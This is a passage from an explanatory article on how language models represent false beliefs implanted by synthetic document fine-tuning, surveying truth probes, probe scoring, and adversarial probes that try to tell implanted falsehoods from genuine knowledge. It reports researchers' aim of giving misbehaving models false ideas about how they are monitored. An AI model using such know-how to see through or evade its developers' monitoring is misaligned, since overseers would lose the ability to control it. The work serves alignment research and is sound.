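# How language models internally represent implanted beliefs compared with learned ones

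## Truth probes, implanted claims and two explanations of what fine-tuning did

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how text continues, and it picks up many facts from the huge amount of text it is trained on. For example, when asked for the right oven temperature for a cake, it will answer 350°F. Developers can then train the model further on a smaller, more specialised set of texts, which is called fine-tuning. If those texts all treat 450°F as the standard temperature, the model will usually start to answer 450°F. It is harder to tell whether the model now represents 450°F as a fact about baking, as it does the facts from its original training, or has only learned to produce a sentence.

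Researchers have practical reasons for planting falsehoods in this way. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) proposed overwriting a model's knowledge of dangerous topics with wrong information, and giving a badly behaved model false ideas about how its developers monitor it. These uses require more than recitation, because a model that recites a false laboratory protocol but retains the real one has not lost the dangerous knowledge. Below, the *implanted claim* is the claim that researchers train into the model (450°F), and the *reference claim* is the true claim that it should displace (350°F).

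Asking a model whether it believes a claim doesn't establish whether it does. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, point out that training can teach a model to say that it believes something, and that its written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. So several groups have studied the numbers that the network computes while producing its answers.

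### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often whole words but sometimes parts of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer revises every token's list, partly by using information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) study in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers.

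We can treat an activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Activations for statements that share a property may lie on the same side of that space, and a simple classifier can find that side.

Of the 320 points, researchers usually read one at the last token of the statement, often its full stop. Information flows only forwards, so at "Paris" the network has not yet reached the country, but at the full stop it can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023) supported this choice with an experiment in *The Geometry of Truth*. They had a model label "The city of Toronto is in Canada" as true or false and saved all its activations. Then they ran it on the same sentence with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto" and pasted in the saved activations one at a time. As one would expect, pasting shifted the answer towards "true" at the city's name and at the very end of the prompt,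 where the model was about to answer. It also did so at the end of the statement, over the last word and the full stop. Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that the model stores a summary of the statement there, including whether it is true.

### How a linear probe works

A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that uses a language model's activation to estimate whether a statement is true. To build one, a researcher collects a few hundred or a few thousand statements of known truth value, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false), both from Marks and Tegmark's data. The researcher runs each statement through the model, saves the last token's activation at one chosen layer and labels it 1 for true or 0 for false. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the language model.

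A logistic probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a single number. The sigmoid maps the score w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1, so p can be read as the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b to raise p for true statements and lower it for false ones. The direction of w is the *truth direction*. The boundary is the set of points where w·h + b = 0, which is where p is one half.

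The mass-mean probe needs no such fitting. Its direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus the mean activation of the false ones:

θ = μ_true − μ_false, and p = sigmoid(θ·h),

once the researcher has centred the data by subtracting the overall mean. Without centring, an offset b does the same job by placing the boundary midway between the two means.

Marks and Tegmark introduced the method because logistic regression can misidentify the direction that represents a feature in a model's activations. Suppose the activations also vary with something unrelated to truth, such as sentence length, and the length direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression will tilt w to cancel the interference from length. That makes a good classifier, but w no longer points along the truth direction.

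A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how a mass-mean probe works. Suppose three true statements have activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3), and three false ones have activations (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so their difference is θ = (3, 1). At the midpoint between the means, (2.5, 1.5), θ·h equals 9, so b = −9. The score for a point (x, y) is 3x + y − 9, which is positive for all three true statements and negative for all three false ones. The probe classifies three new claims as follows.

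| New claim | Activation | Score | p | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 4 | 0.98 | true |
| B | (1, 3) | −3 | 0.05 | false |
| C | (2, 3.2) | 0.2 | 0.55 | close to the boundary |

An implanted claim that moved from B to A during fine-tuning would have crossed from the false side to the true side. Most experiments on implanted claims test for this kind of move.

Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected mass-mean probe, p = sigmoid(θ·Σ⁻¹h), where the covariance matrix Σ describes how the activations spread around the mean of their own class. They use it when the new statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. On the six points above, the correction changes the direction from (3, 1) to one proportional to (9, −5). The corrected probe still classifies every training point correctly, but it classifies claim C as false, with p close to zero, because C combines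 a low first number with a high second one, unlike any training statement. Two probes with perfect training scores can therefore classify an unusual point in opposite ways. An implanted claim may well be such a point, since a probe trained on general knowledge had no implanted claims in its training data.

### The evidence for linear truth directions

Researchers tried to read truth from activations before they took an interest in implanted claims. Azaria and Mitchell trained non-linear classifiers to do this, while Burns and colleagues found a direction without truth labels, by searching for one along which a statement and its opposite are far apart. Both methods generalised poorly in places. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on sentences containing "not", which suggests that the classifiers had learned a feature that merely correlates with truth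 in simple sentences, such as the close association between "Paris" and "France".

Marks and Tegmark tested this more strictly on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. They used short, uncontroversial statements and checked whether a probe trained on one topic also worked on another. In the two larger models it often did. Probes trained only on comparisons between numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") reached more than 95% accuracy on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later re-checked this result and confirmed that shared wording cannot explain it. A classifier given only the wording scored 0.49 on the same transfer, which is chance, against 0.97 for the published probes.

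The probes transferred unevenly. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a probe trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements had an accuracy of 0.07 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in the 70-billion-parameter model. A score of 0.07 is far worse than guessing, so the probe got almost every answer backwards. This fits Marks and Tegmark's plots of the activations, where true and false statements separated along opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison in the 13-billion model, but along a common direction in the 70-billion model. They concluded that a general notion of truth emerges with scale, and their remedy was to train probes on statements together with their opposites.

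They also tested whether the model uses the direction, by adding θ to the activation of a false statement and checking whether the model then treated the statement as true. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels the false statement "true" as confidently as it labels true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for changing false to true and 0.97 for changing true to false. Logistic regression on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. A probe can therefore be accurate without having found the direction the model relies on.

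The probes might be detecting how *likely* a text is rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark argued against this using negated sentences, in which a likely completion can be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets of this sort. However, the direction for likely text worked surprisingly well in some of the intervention tests, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. Their simple statements also cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", which matters a good deal for implanted claims.

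Later work has narrowed the finding without overturning it. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on other plain city statements, but between layers 4 and 10 they gave reversed readings on the negated versions. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. For arithmetic and for statements that require counting, a usable direction appeared only later in the network. Probe readings therefore depend on the layer, and the middle layers are the sensible place to look for simple facts.

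*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a network trained only to predict text keeps track of truth because false statements tend to occur together, so detecting one helps it predict what follows. In a corpus of news articles with labels for each event, two event mentions from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as they would be if they were independent (0.0009 against 0.00044). The researchers then trained a very small network on data with a similar pattern. Each example contained a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, and the attributes were either both correct or both random. The network first memorised which attribute belongs to which subject. Its activations began to separate true examples from false ones along a line only later.

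In that toy world, "true" means only "frequent in the training data for this subject". If large models work in a similar way, tens of thousands of new documents repeating one falsehood might shift its reading on a truth probe, because they change what is frequent. That is an extrapolation from a one-layer network, and large models may do something more elaborate.

### Implanting a claim with synthetic documents

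*Synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF) supplies such documents. Wang and colleagues begin with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the implanted claim is true. A language model extracts the key facts from it, lists kinds of document that might mention them (textbook passages, news stories, recipes), then drafts and revises tens of thousands of these documents. The target model trains on them with the same objective as in its original training, predicting the next token. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because without the web pages the model brought up the implanted claim in answer to unrelated questions. Since the training data are documents rather than model answers to questions about the claim, a model that later asserts the claim in conversation has already transferred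 something it learned from documents to a different format.

How well this works depends on the model's prior knowledge. Slocum and colleagues sort implanted claims into four plausibility categories, listed here from least to most conflict with that knowledge.

| Category | Example of an implanted claim | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| After-cutoff events | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data, which end earlier |
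| Before-cutoff events | In 2022 the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league | Some news coverage, but no basic knowledge |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

The boundaries between categories are rough. Wang and colleagues class the claim about baking cakes at 450°F as an egregious falsehood, along with a false law of gravity, although far less of what a model knows depends on oven temperatures than on gravity.

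### World-model change and assertion reflex

When a fine-tuned model asserts an implanted claim, there are two competing explanations of what the fine-tuning did. The *world-model change* hypothesis is that the model now treats the claim as a fact and uses it wherever it is relevant. The *assertion reflex* hypothesis is that the model has learned only to state the claim when cued, and its other knowledge is unchanged. Slocum and colleagues draw much the same contrast between "mere parroting" and deep changes that resemble genuine belief.

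Both explanations account for the answer "450°F". They come apart over other statements, and over the activations.

| Statement | Example | World-model change | Assertion reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted claim | Cakes bake at 450°F | Reading moves to true | Reading stays false, though the model asserts the claim |
| Reference claim | Cakes bake at 350°F | Reading moves to false | Reading stays true |
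| Related claims | A cake baked at 350°F comes out underdone | Readings shift the way the implanted claim implies | Readings stay put |
| Control claims | Sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins | No shift | No shift |

The implanted claim's row is the least informative about whether the world model changed, because a shallow edit might alter the reading for only that sentence. The reference claim is a harder test, because someone who really thinks that cakes bake at 450°F must also think that 350°F is wrong. This test is weaker for events after the training cutoff. The model never learned what happened in January 2025, so it may have no stored reference claim for fine-tuning to displace or for a reflex to leave intact.

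Related claims are the furthest-reaching test of an implanted belief. The LessWrong post *what happens when you train models on false facts* gives the expected result as P(B) < P(B | I) < 1, where I is the implanted claim and B is a related one. Accepting I should make B more probable but not certain, and the negation of B less probable. One example in the post pairs the implanted claim that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024 with the related claim that school curricula in the natural sciences changed in 2025. The connection has to be loose enough that B is not a paraphrase of I, because a reflex could easily cover paraphrases.

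When an implanted claim is egregiously false, it is sometimes unclear how related claims should change. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the year might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues give this example as a reason to write a long universe context, which can settle such questions in advance. If the context doesn't cover a related claim, and the model's treatment of that claim doesn't change, this is not necessarily evidence against world-model change.

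Control claims can't be used to decide between the two explanations, because both predict that the probe's scores on them will stay the same. Researchers include them because fine-tuning can shift activations in general, which changes the probe's scores on control claims as well as on the implanted one. If the control scores change as much as the implanted claim's score, there is little evidence that fine-tuning affected the implanted claim specifically.

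A model need not fit the same column of the table in every case. Fine-tuning might change facts closely related to the implanted claim but not more distant ones, or it might work for a claim about a golfer's career and fail for one about gravity. It might also leave the model with two accounts, with the context determining which one it uses. Wang and colleagues found an example of this last possibility when they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on documents describing gravity as following an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve an ordinary physics problem, but when given descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the inverse square law.

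## A general-knowledge truth probe applied to a 70-billion-parameter model

Claude 3.5 Haiku's conflicting answers about gravity show why Wang and colleagues did not rely on behaviour alone. They also built a truth probe, hoping that activations would depend less on a question's context than answers do. They trained this mass-mean probe on a middle layer of Haiku, using 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between Spanish and English from Marks and Tegmark's data. Its accuracy averaged 0.95 on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and about which of two numbers is larger.

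They then tested the probe on their twelve implanted claims: four after-cutoff events, four before-cutoff events and four egregious falsehoods. Each claim had a set of two-option questions, with one option matching the implanted claim and the other matching the reference claim. They joined each option to its question to make two statements per question. The probe classified many of the implanted statements as true and many of the reference statements as false. Wang and colleagues found the same on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. For this model they trained the probe on a different dataset, DBpedia14, because probes trained on it generalised better.

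They also compared the two statements within each pair, and overall the implanted one scored higher. This is a weaker result than crossing the boundary, because an implanted statement with p = 0.4 scores higher than a reference statement with p = 0.3 even though the probe classifies both as false.

For the events after the model's training cutoff, Wang and colleagues chose surprising real ones, such as the fatal shooting of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024. Before any fine-tuning, the model sometimes already preferred the false version, in which he survived. The synthetic documents may therefore not be the only reason the probe classifies such a false claim as true.

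### The probe and its training data

Six months later, Slocum and colleagues ran a larger version of the measurement on Llama 3.3 70B, with 24 implanted claims and three ways of implanting them. They used a *standard probe*, a truth probe trained only on general knowledge and then applied to implanted claims.

The researchers took their training items from DBpedia14, a set of short descriptions of real entities, each labeled with one of 14 categories such as company, artist or plant. For each item, they asked the model which of two topics a description matched and wrote in one of the two as the model's reply. If the description was of Líneas Aéreas La Urraca, a Colombian airline, and the topics were "company" and "plant", the item was true when the reply was "company" and false otherwise. They built 200 true and false items, saved the activation at the last token of each reply from layer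 35 of 80, and trained a logistic regression probe on these activations.

Each activation in this model has 8,192 numbers, so the probe has 8,192 weights, fitted to only 200 examples. In that many dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate 200 points, even with random labels. Perfect accuracy on the training examples wouldn't show that the probe detects truth, so it has to be tested on other data. Slocum and colleagues report that the probe generalised well to Marks and Tegmark's simple true and false statements.

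That check also helps with a quirk of the training items. The description of La Urraca contains the word "airline", so a probe could do well on DBpedia14 just by detecting whether a reply fits the text above it. "The city of Baghdad is in China" has no text above it, so a probe that classifies it correctly must be using information about cities stored in the model.

The researchers trained the probe on the edited model, after implanting the claim. This is sensible because an edit that shifts all of the model's activations in some direction also shifts those for the training items, and the probe's boundary moves with them. A probe trained on the original model might mistake such a shift for a change specific to the implanted claim.

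### Scoring the cake claim

For each implanted claim, Slocum and colleagues took 40 two-option questions and turned each into an implanted statement and a reference statement, as Wang and colleagues had done. Their score, the "implanted belief rate", is the proportion of times that the probe inverts the real truth values:

rate = (number of questions with p(implanted) > ½ and p(reference) < ½) / (number of questions).

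In the implanted version of the cake claim, professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract, olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter. The example below uses invented probabilities to show how the score would work on four questions.

| Question | Implanted answer | p | Reference answer | p | Inverted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
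| Oven temperature | 450°F | 0.93 | 350°F | 0.08 | Yes |
| State of the butter | Frozen | 0.81 | Room temperature | 0.30 | Yes |
| Amount of vanilla | A quarter of a cup | 0.88 | A teaspoon | 0.64 | No, both read as true |
| Vinegar in the batter | Add it | 0.41 | Leave it out | 0.72 | No |

Two of the four pairs count, so the rate is 50%. The vanilla question fails because the probe classifies both the implanted answer and the reference answer as true. The score is fairly demanding, since a model that added the implanted claim to its knowledge but kept the old one would score zero, however confidently the probe classified the implanted claim as true.

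The same eight readings give different results when counted in other ways. The within-pair comparison that Wang and colleagues used gives 75%, since the implanted answer has the higher p in three of the four pairs. Counting single statements gives 62.5%, because the probe misclassifies five of the eight. Slocum and colleagues' definition most naturally refers to pairs, but they also describe a high score as a high "error rate" of the probe, which would suit single statements too. The choice affects the chance level, since a probe that guessed at random, independently for each statement, would score 25% on pairs and 50% on single statements.

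### Synthetic documents, prompts and direct edits

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two other methods. For *prompting*, they left the model's weights unchanged and put the false information in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. To make prompting a strong competitor, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 prompts for each claim, as convincing as it could make them, and kept the one that worked best when the model had to choose between descriptions of the true and the false version. In a separate comparison, pasting the universe context into the system prompt worked less well.

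The third method, *AlphaEdit*, changes the weights directly. It takes an edit of the form "the optimal temperature for cake baking is 350°F → 450°F" and searches for a layer that holds the existing fact. Within that layer it alters one weight matrix W. Let k be the activation that the matrix receives for the subject of the sentence, and v the output that leads the model to the new answer. AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ such that

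(W + Δ)k = v, while ΔK₀ = 0.

The columns of K₀ are activations the researchers collected from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The second condition means the edit adds nothing to the matrix's output for those activations, which should protect the model's other knowledge.

SDF and prompting both achieved high implanted belief rates on most claims, but not on the most egregious ones. The probe also classified the reference claims as false. A model trained on the cake documents should therefore match the first row of the table, where the probe classifies 450°F as true and 350°F as false. Slocum and colleagues plot the rates by category and summarise them in words, without a table of percentages.

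The researchers do not list AlphaEdit among the methods that achieve high rates, and they say direct editing generally did poorly on their tests. It often implanted one aspect of a claim and left the rest unchanged. This is partly because AlphaEdit needs a short subject and a short object, while a universe context is several paragraphs long. The researchers split each context into single sentences, but "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" has too little detail to connect it with a story about Kansas and abortion, and a sentence with enough background gives the editing method a noisy activation to work from. Generating more rewrites of each sentence did not consistently improve the results. AlphaEdit might do better on an isolated fact such as the oven temperature, so the comparison is mainly evidence against using it to implant detailed narratives.

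One reason for caution about the SDF result is that Slocum and colleagues developed their procedure by trying out variations on Llama 3 70B. Gemma and Qwen 3 models scored about 20% lower on some behavioural tests. Their probe readings might be lower too, but this experiment covers only Llama.

Wang and colleagues had earlier also used DBpedia14 and Llama 3.3 70B, but with a mass-mean probe instead of logistic regression. Both kinds of probe tended to classify implanted claims as true, which makes it less likely that the readings are an accident of one fitting method. In Marks and Tegmark's interventions, the mass-mean direction had much more effect on the model's answers than the logistic regression direction.

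### Why egregious claims differ

Slocum and colleagues looked for a way to predict which claims SDF could implant. The unedited model's ratings of each claim, on a scale from 1 (inconceivable) to 10 (true), predicted success only weakly. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false option in two-option questions was a better predictor. It accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in success across claims on most of their measures (r² near 0.6).

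A plausible explanation is that the synthetic documents compete with the text from the model's original training. The documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them contain around 20 million tokens. That is probably more text than the original training data contained about whether a golfer joined a league, but it is very little compared with all the text that assumes ordinary arithmetic. One of the egregious claims, that 2+2 gives different results in different places, conflicts with nearly every calculation the model was trained on.

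The effect of the number of documents fits this account. On the behavioural tests, the models began to favour the false answers somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. By 10,000, they gave the false answer at high rates for before-cutoff events and subtle technical falsehoods, while the rate for egregious claims kept rising with more documents. This suggests that at least some egregious claims differ from the others in degree rather than in kind. A large enough corpus might also change how the probe classifies the gravity claim, but the experiment doesn't test that.

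The egregious category contains nine varied claims, compared with five in each of the other categories. Besides the claims about cakes, gravity and arithmetic, it includes claims that Western intelligence fabricated the Berlin Wall, that New Zealand has a third main island, and that programmers habitually skip any code that follows an "ignore below" comment. The claim about programmers contradicts no science. Slocum and colleagues say that the rates fell for the *most* egregious facts, so others in the category may still have high scores, and results for the gravity claim may not hold for the cake claim.

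The scoring rule may also widen the gap. A pair counts only if the probe classifies the reference claim as false, and for an egregious falsehood the reference claim is among the best-supported claims the model has learned. If fine-tuning on the gravity documents made the probe classify the inverse cube law as true, but the probe still classified the inverse square law as true, the rate would be zero, the same as if the documents had changed nothing.

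### What a middling score can mean

The rate counts classifications, and each classification records only which side of the boundary an activation is on. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't show that the model placed the claim midway between true and false. At least three quite different patterns over 40 questions would produce the same rate.

| Pattern | Readings of implanted statements | Readings of reference statements | Inverted pairs |
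|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | All close to 0.5, half of them just above | All close to 0.5, on the opposite side from their partners | 20 of 40 |
| Split by question | 20 near 0.95, 20 near 0.05 | 20 near 0.05, 20 near 0.95 | 20 of 40 |
| Reference claim half displaced | All near 0.95 | 20 near 0.05, 20 near 0.95 | 20 of 40 |

Only the borderline pattern resembles an in-between state. In the split pattern, the model might represent the details about the oven and the butter as the documents describe them, and those about the vanilla and the vinegar as it did before. It would then have learned only some parts of the claim, without being uncertain about any of them. In the last pattern, the model represents the whole implanted claim as true but also still represents half of what contradicts it as true, so on 20 questions the probe classifies two incompatible answers as true.

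A category average of 50% could mean that every claim scores about 50%, or that some score close to 100% and others close to zero. Scores also vary by chance. If the true rate is 50%, a score measured on 40 independent questions has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Questions about the same claim are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger.

Slocum and colleagues report rates but not the underlying probabilities, so we cannot tell from their results which pattern applies. The results do suggest that claims within the egregious category differ from each other. Wang and colleagues published less detail about their probe, but they showed the readings of implanted and reference statements separately, which would at least reveal the last pattern in the table if it were present. Both groups have released their code, and a histogram of p for each claim would help a lot in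 identifying the pattern.

Even a histogram would need careful interpretation, because p = 0.6 from a probe is not a 60% degree of belief. When a flat boundary separates the training items perfectly, logistic regression keeps improving its fit by making the weights larger, which pushes every p towards 0 or 1. How far depends on a setting that limits the size of the weights, so the same activations can look borderline with one setting and confident with another. Facts the model has half-learned, such as the populations of obscure towns, would provide a better scale. If implanted claims had similar scores, "in between" would be a fair description of them.

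The LessWrong post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like behavioural tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. If so, a middling score may not measure any single quantity, and the split pattern is what we would expect.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the probe on short chats that gave the answer as a sentence instead of a letter, with 40 chats in line with each implanted claim and 40 in line with the truth. The rates for SDF and prompting were more moderate on these chats than on the multiple-choice questions, but the rate for the *unedited* model was also high, although it had not been taught anything false. The researchers suspect that their probe, which they trained on multiple-choice items, generalises less well to chats, and this probably explains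 the moderate scores. The unedited model's high error rate makes the scores after editing hard to interpret, and is a good reason to compare every such score with the unedited model's.

### Prompted claims also read as true

The prompting result is the biggest problem for this probe. With the system prompt in place, the probe classifies 450°F as true and 350°F as false, much as it does after SDF. But the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps what it learned about baking and will go back to 350°F if the user deletes the prompt.

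This is possible because the last token's activation also draws on the system prompt, so the probe's reading reflects the context as well as the knowledge stored in the weights. The prompting result shows that probes are not robust to a context that asserts the claim outright, although Wang and colleagues had hoped that probes, unlike answers, would be robust to context.

In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Slocum and colleagues write that prompting and SDF both "fool standard truth probes". They say a high probe error rate suggests that the model genuinely believes the implanted claim, but their own findings contradict this for prompting. Prompted models often abandon the claim when another model argues against it, while SDF models mostly keep it. The researchers conclude that prompting doesn't truly change the underlying beliefs. The standard probe gives similar readings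 for both methods, so it can't distinguish a shallow belief from a deep one.

One possibility is that the probe detects whether a reply matches the one the model would have given. In the multiple-choice format the reply is a single letter, and the model has already processed the question and both options when it reaches that letter. An activation that registered whether the letter was the one the model predicted would track truth on DBpedia14, where the model answers correctly. It would also mark as true any claim the model has come to assert, however it came to do so. The probe would then mostly repeat the behavioural result. Its good performance on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a model also predicts how a plain statement will end.

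Another possibility is that a prompted model does represent the claim as true for as long as the prompt is there, much as people rely on a briefing until somebody points out a mistake in it. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models also use the implanted claim in tasks that never mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, which would not be expected of a model that only recites the claim. If this explanation is right, the representation is easy to change, but a single probe reading taken when nothing contradicts the claim can't show that.

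Either way, the prompting result makes a probe reading of "true" weaker evidence that the model's world model has changed. The simplest form of the assertion reflex hypothesis predicts that the implanted claim will still read as false, and the readings after SDF count against it. They don't rule out a subtler version, in which fine-tuning acts like a permanent system prompt that supplies the false claim whenever baking comes up and leaves the older knowledge intact. The standard probe would classify 450°F as true and 350°F as false in such a model too.

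Slocum and colleagues repeated the probe readings after telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The rates fell more for prompted claims than for SDF claims, which is evidence that SDF claims are harder to dislodge inside the network as well as in the answers. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a prompted model can discount the suspicious text in front of it, while an SDF model would have to work out which of its many beliefs the warning refers to.

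In the paper's introduction, Slocum and colleagues say that prompted beliefs have "internal representations distinct from those of genuine knowledge" and that the model in some sense knows the claims are false. In the main standard-probe result, however, prompted claims resembled genuine knowledge. The drop under scrutiny gives the introduction's claim some support, but the claim rests mainly on a separate test with adversarial probes, whose training data include implanted claims labelled by their real truth value. Those probes identified prompted falsehoods as false, and the only implanted claims they missed were plausible ones implanted with SDF. That test used Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller than the model in the standard-probe experiment.

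## A search for any feature that separates implanted falsehoods from knowledge

A standard probe measures activations along a single direction, the one that best separated true from false statements in its training data. Each activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so two activations can score the same along that direction and still differ in many other ways. When a standard probe classifies an implanted claim as true, the result therefore shows only that the claim's activation resembles those of true statements along that direction.

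An implanted claim would be indistinguishable from knowledge only if it passed every check of this kind, including checks that someone designed using other implanted falsehoods. The difference matters to Slocum and colleagues for a practical reason, which is that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about SDF might notice a telltale feature and infer that the claims carrying it are false, even if the feature had nothing to do with truth.

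They look for such a feature by training *adversarial probes* on implanted claims labelled with their real truth values. For the cake claim, the statement with 450°F is labelled "false" and the one with 350°F "true", whatever the model now answers. Training then pushes the probe towards anything in the activations that distinguishes the implanted falsehoods from true statements.

If no linear probe can do this reliably, the implanted claim is *linearly indiscriminable* from genuine knowledge. More exactly, there are then no weights w and offset b for which

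w·h + b > 0 for true statements, and w·h + b < 0 for false ones, including the implanted ones,

on claims outside the probe's training data. The restriction to new claims is essential, because a probe with 4,096 weights could simply memorise a few dozen statements about cakes.

### Sixty claims in one model

Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true claims into a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, using 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, or about 800 million tokens in total. To save computation, they chose a small model and left out the ordinary web pages they usually mix in. They also collected 20 claims that they did not implant. Each of the 60 claims, with the questions about it, forms a "domain".

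The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Turn the two-option questions in each domain into true and false statements, and save the edited model's activations for them at layer 15 of 32.
2. Set one domain aside.
3. Train a linear probe on the statements from the other 59 domains, using their real truth values as labels.
4. Apply the probe to the domain set aside, and check whether it classifies the false statements there as false.
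5. Repeat with a different domain set aside, until each has had its turn.

Suppose the cake claim is set aside. The probe then trains on 19 other implanted falsehoods, on subjects such as Roman concrete or a vote in Kansas, along with the 20 implanted truths and the 20 claims left alone. None of these statements is about cakes, so if the probe classifies 450°F as false, it must be using something the cake claim has in common with falsehoods on other subjects.

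### What the implanted true claims control for

SDF may affect a model's activations in ways unrelated to whether the implanted claims are false. The model learned these claims late, from documents written by another language model, and its activations might reflect either fact. If every implanted claim in the probe's training data were false, the probe could learn to detect claims from synthetic documents instead of false claims. The researchers also implanted true claims with the same pipeline and labelled them true, so the probe can't treat every implanted claim as false and still match the labels.

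An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose each activation held only two numbers, one for how true the statement seems by the usual standard and one for how strong a trace the synthetic documents left on it. Take a probe with the score

truth − 1.2 × trace − 0.2.

| Statement | Truth | Trace | Label | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, left alone | 1 | 0 | true | 0.8 | Yes |
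| False, left alone | 0 | 0 | false | −0.2 | Yes |
| Reference claim | 0.4 | 0 | true | 0.2 | Yes |
| Implanted false claim | 1 | 1 | false | −0.4 | Yes |
| Implanted true claim | 1 | 1 | true | −0.4 | No |

This probe detects the implanted falsehood only by the trace that implanting left, though without the last row it would look like a perfect detector of falsehoods. In that row, the implanted true claim has exactly the same activation as the implanted false one but the opposite label, so no probe can classify both correctly. To classify all five rows correctly, a probe would need another number that differs between implanted falsehoods and implanted truths.

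The control accounts only for effects that SDF has equally on true and false claims. If the documents about false claims differ in style from those about true ones, a probe can still use that difference.

### The claims that the probes missed

The adversarial probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false, but they missed all of the after-cutoff events and three of the five before-cutoff events. If the 20 false claims divide evenly among the four plausibility categories, the probes detected 12 and missed eight. Slocum and colleagues conclude that SDF can make highly plausible falsehoods impossible for a linear probe to distinguish from genuine knowledge.

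The events after the model's training cutoff only weakly support this conclusion. One implanted claim is that Bashar al-Assad's government crushed an uprising in December 2024, when the government actually fell. The model's earlier training covered neither outcome, so it learned nothing that could mark the implanted version as false. It may also have assigned a higher probability to the false versions of such surprising events even before fine-tuning. A probe would therefore probably fail to identify these claims as false, whether fine-tuning had changed the model's world model or had only taught it an assertion reflex.

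The three before-cutoff events are more interesting because the original training data contained the truth about them, though how much it contained varies a good deal. The five events in this category range from the 2022 Kansas abortion referendum, which news outlets covered heavily, to the supposed extinction of Jedek, a little-known language of Peninsular Malaysia. If the probes missed the Kansas claim, fine-tuning hid a falsehood that conflicted with well-documented knowledge. If they missed only obscure claims such as the one about Jedek, the result is closer to that for after-cutoff events.

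Slocum and colleagues also repeated the experiment without the implanted true claims in the probe's data. This makes the probe's task easier, since it can use any trace of synthetic training as evidence of falsity. The new probes were better at detecting before-cutoff falsehoods, although they still mostly classified two of the five as true. They also still missed all the after-cutoff events.

The researchers take the improvement as a sign that SDF leaves detectable traces of synthetic data. That is likely, but the rerun also raised the share of implanted falsehoods from a third of the domains to half, so training put more weight on getting them right. Dropping the 20 claims left alone, and keeping the implanted truths as a control, would have raised the share by the same amount and given some idea of how much of the improvement came from the change in proportions.

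### Comparing the probe with interpretable features

A probe's weights are thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, so a successful adversarial probe doesn't reveal what it has found. Slocum and colleagues looked for an answer with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that breaks activations into parts that people can interpret. It approximates each activation as a sum

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c,

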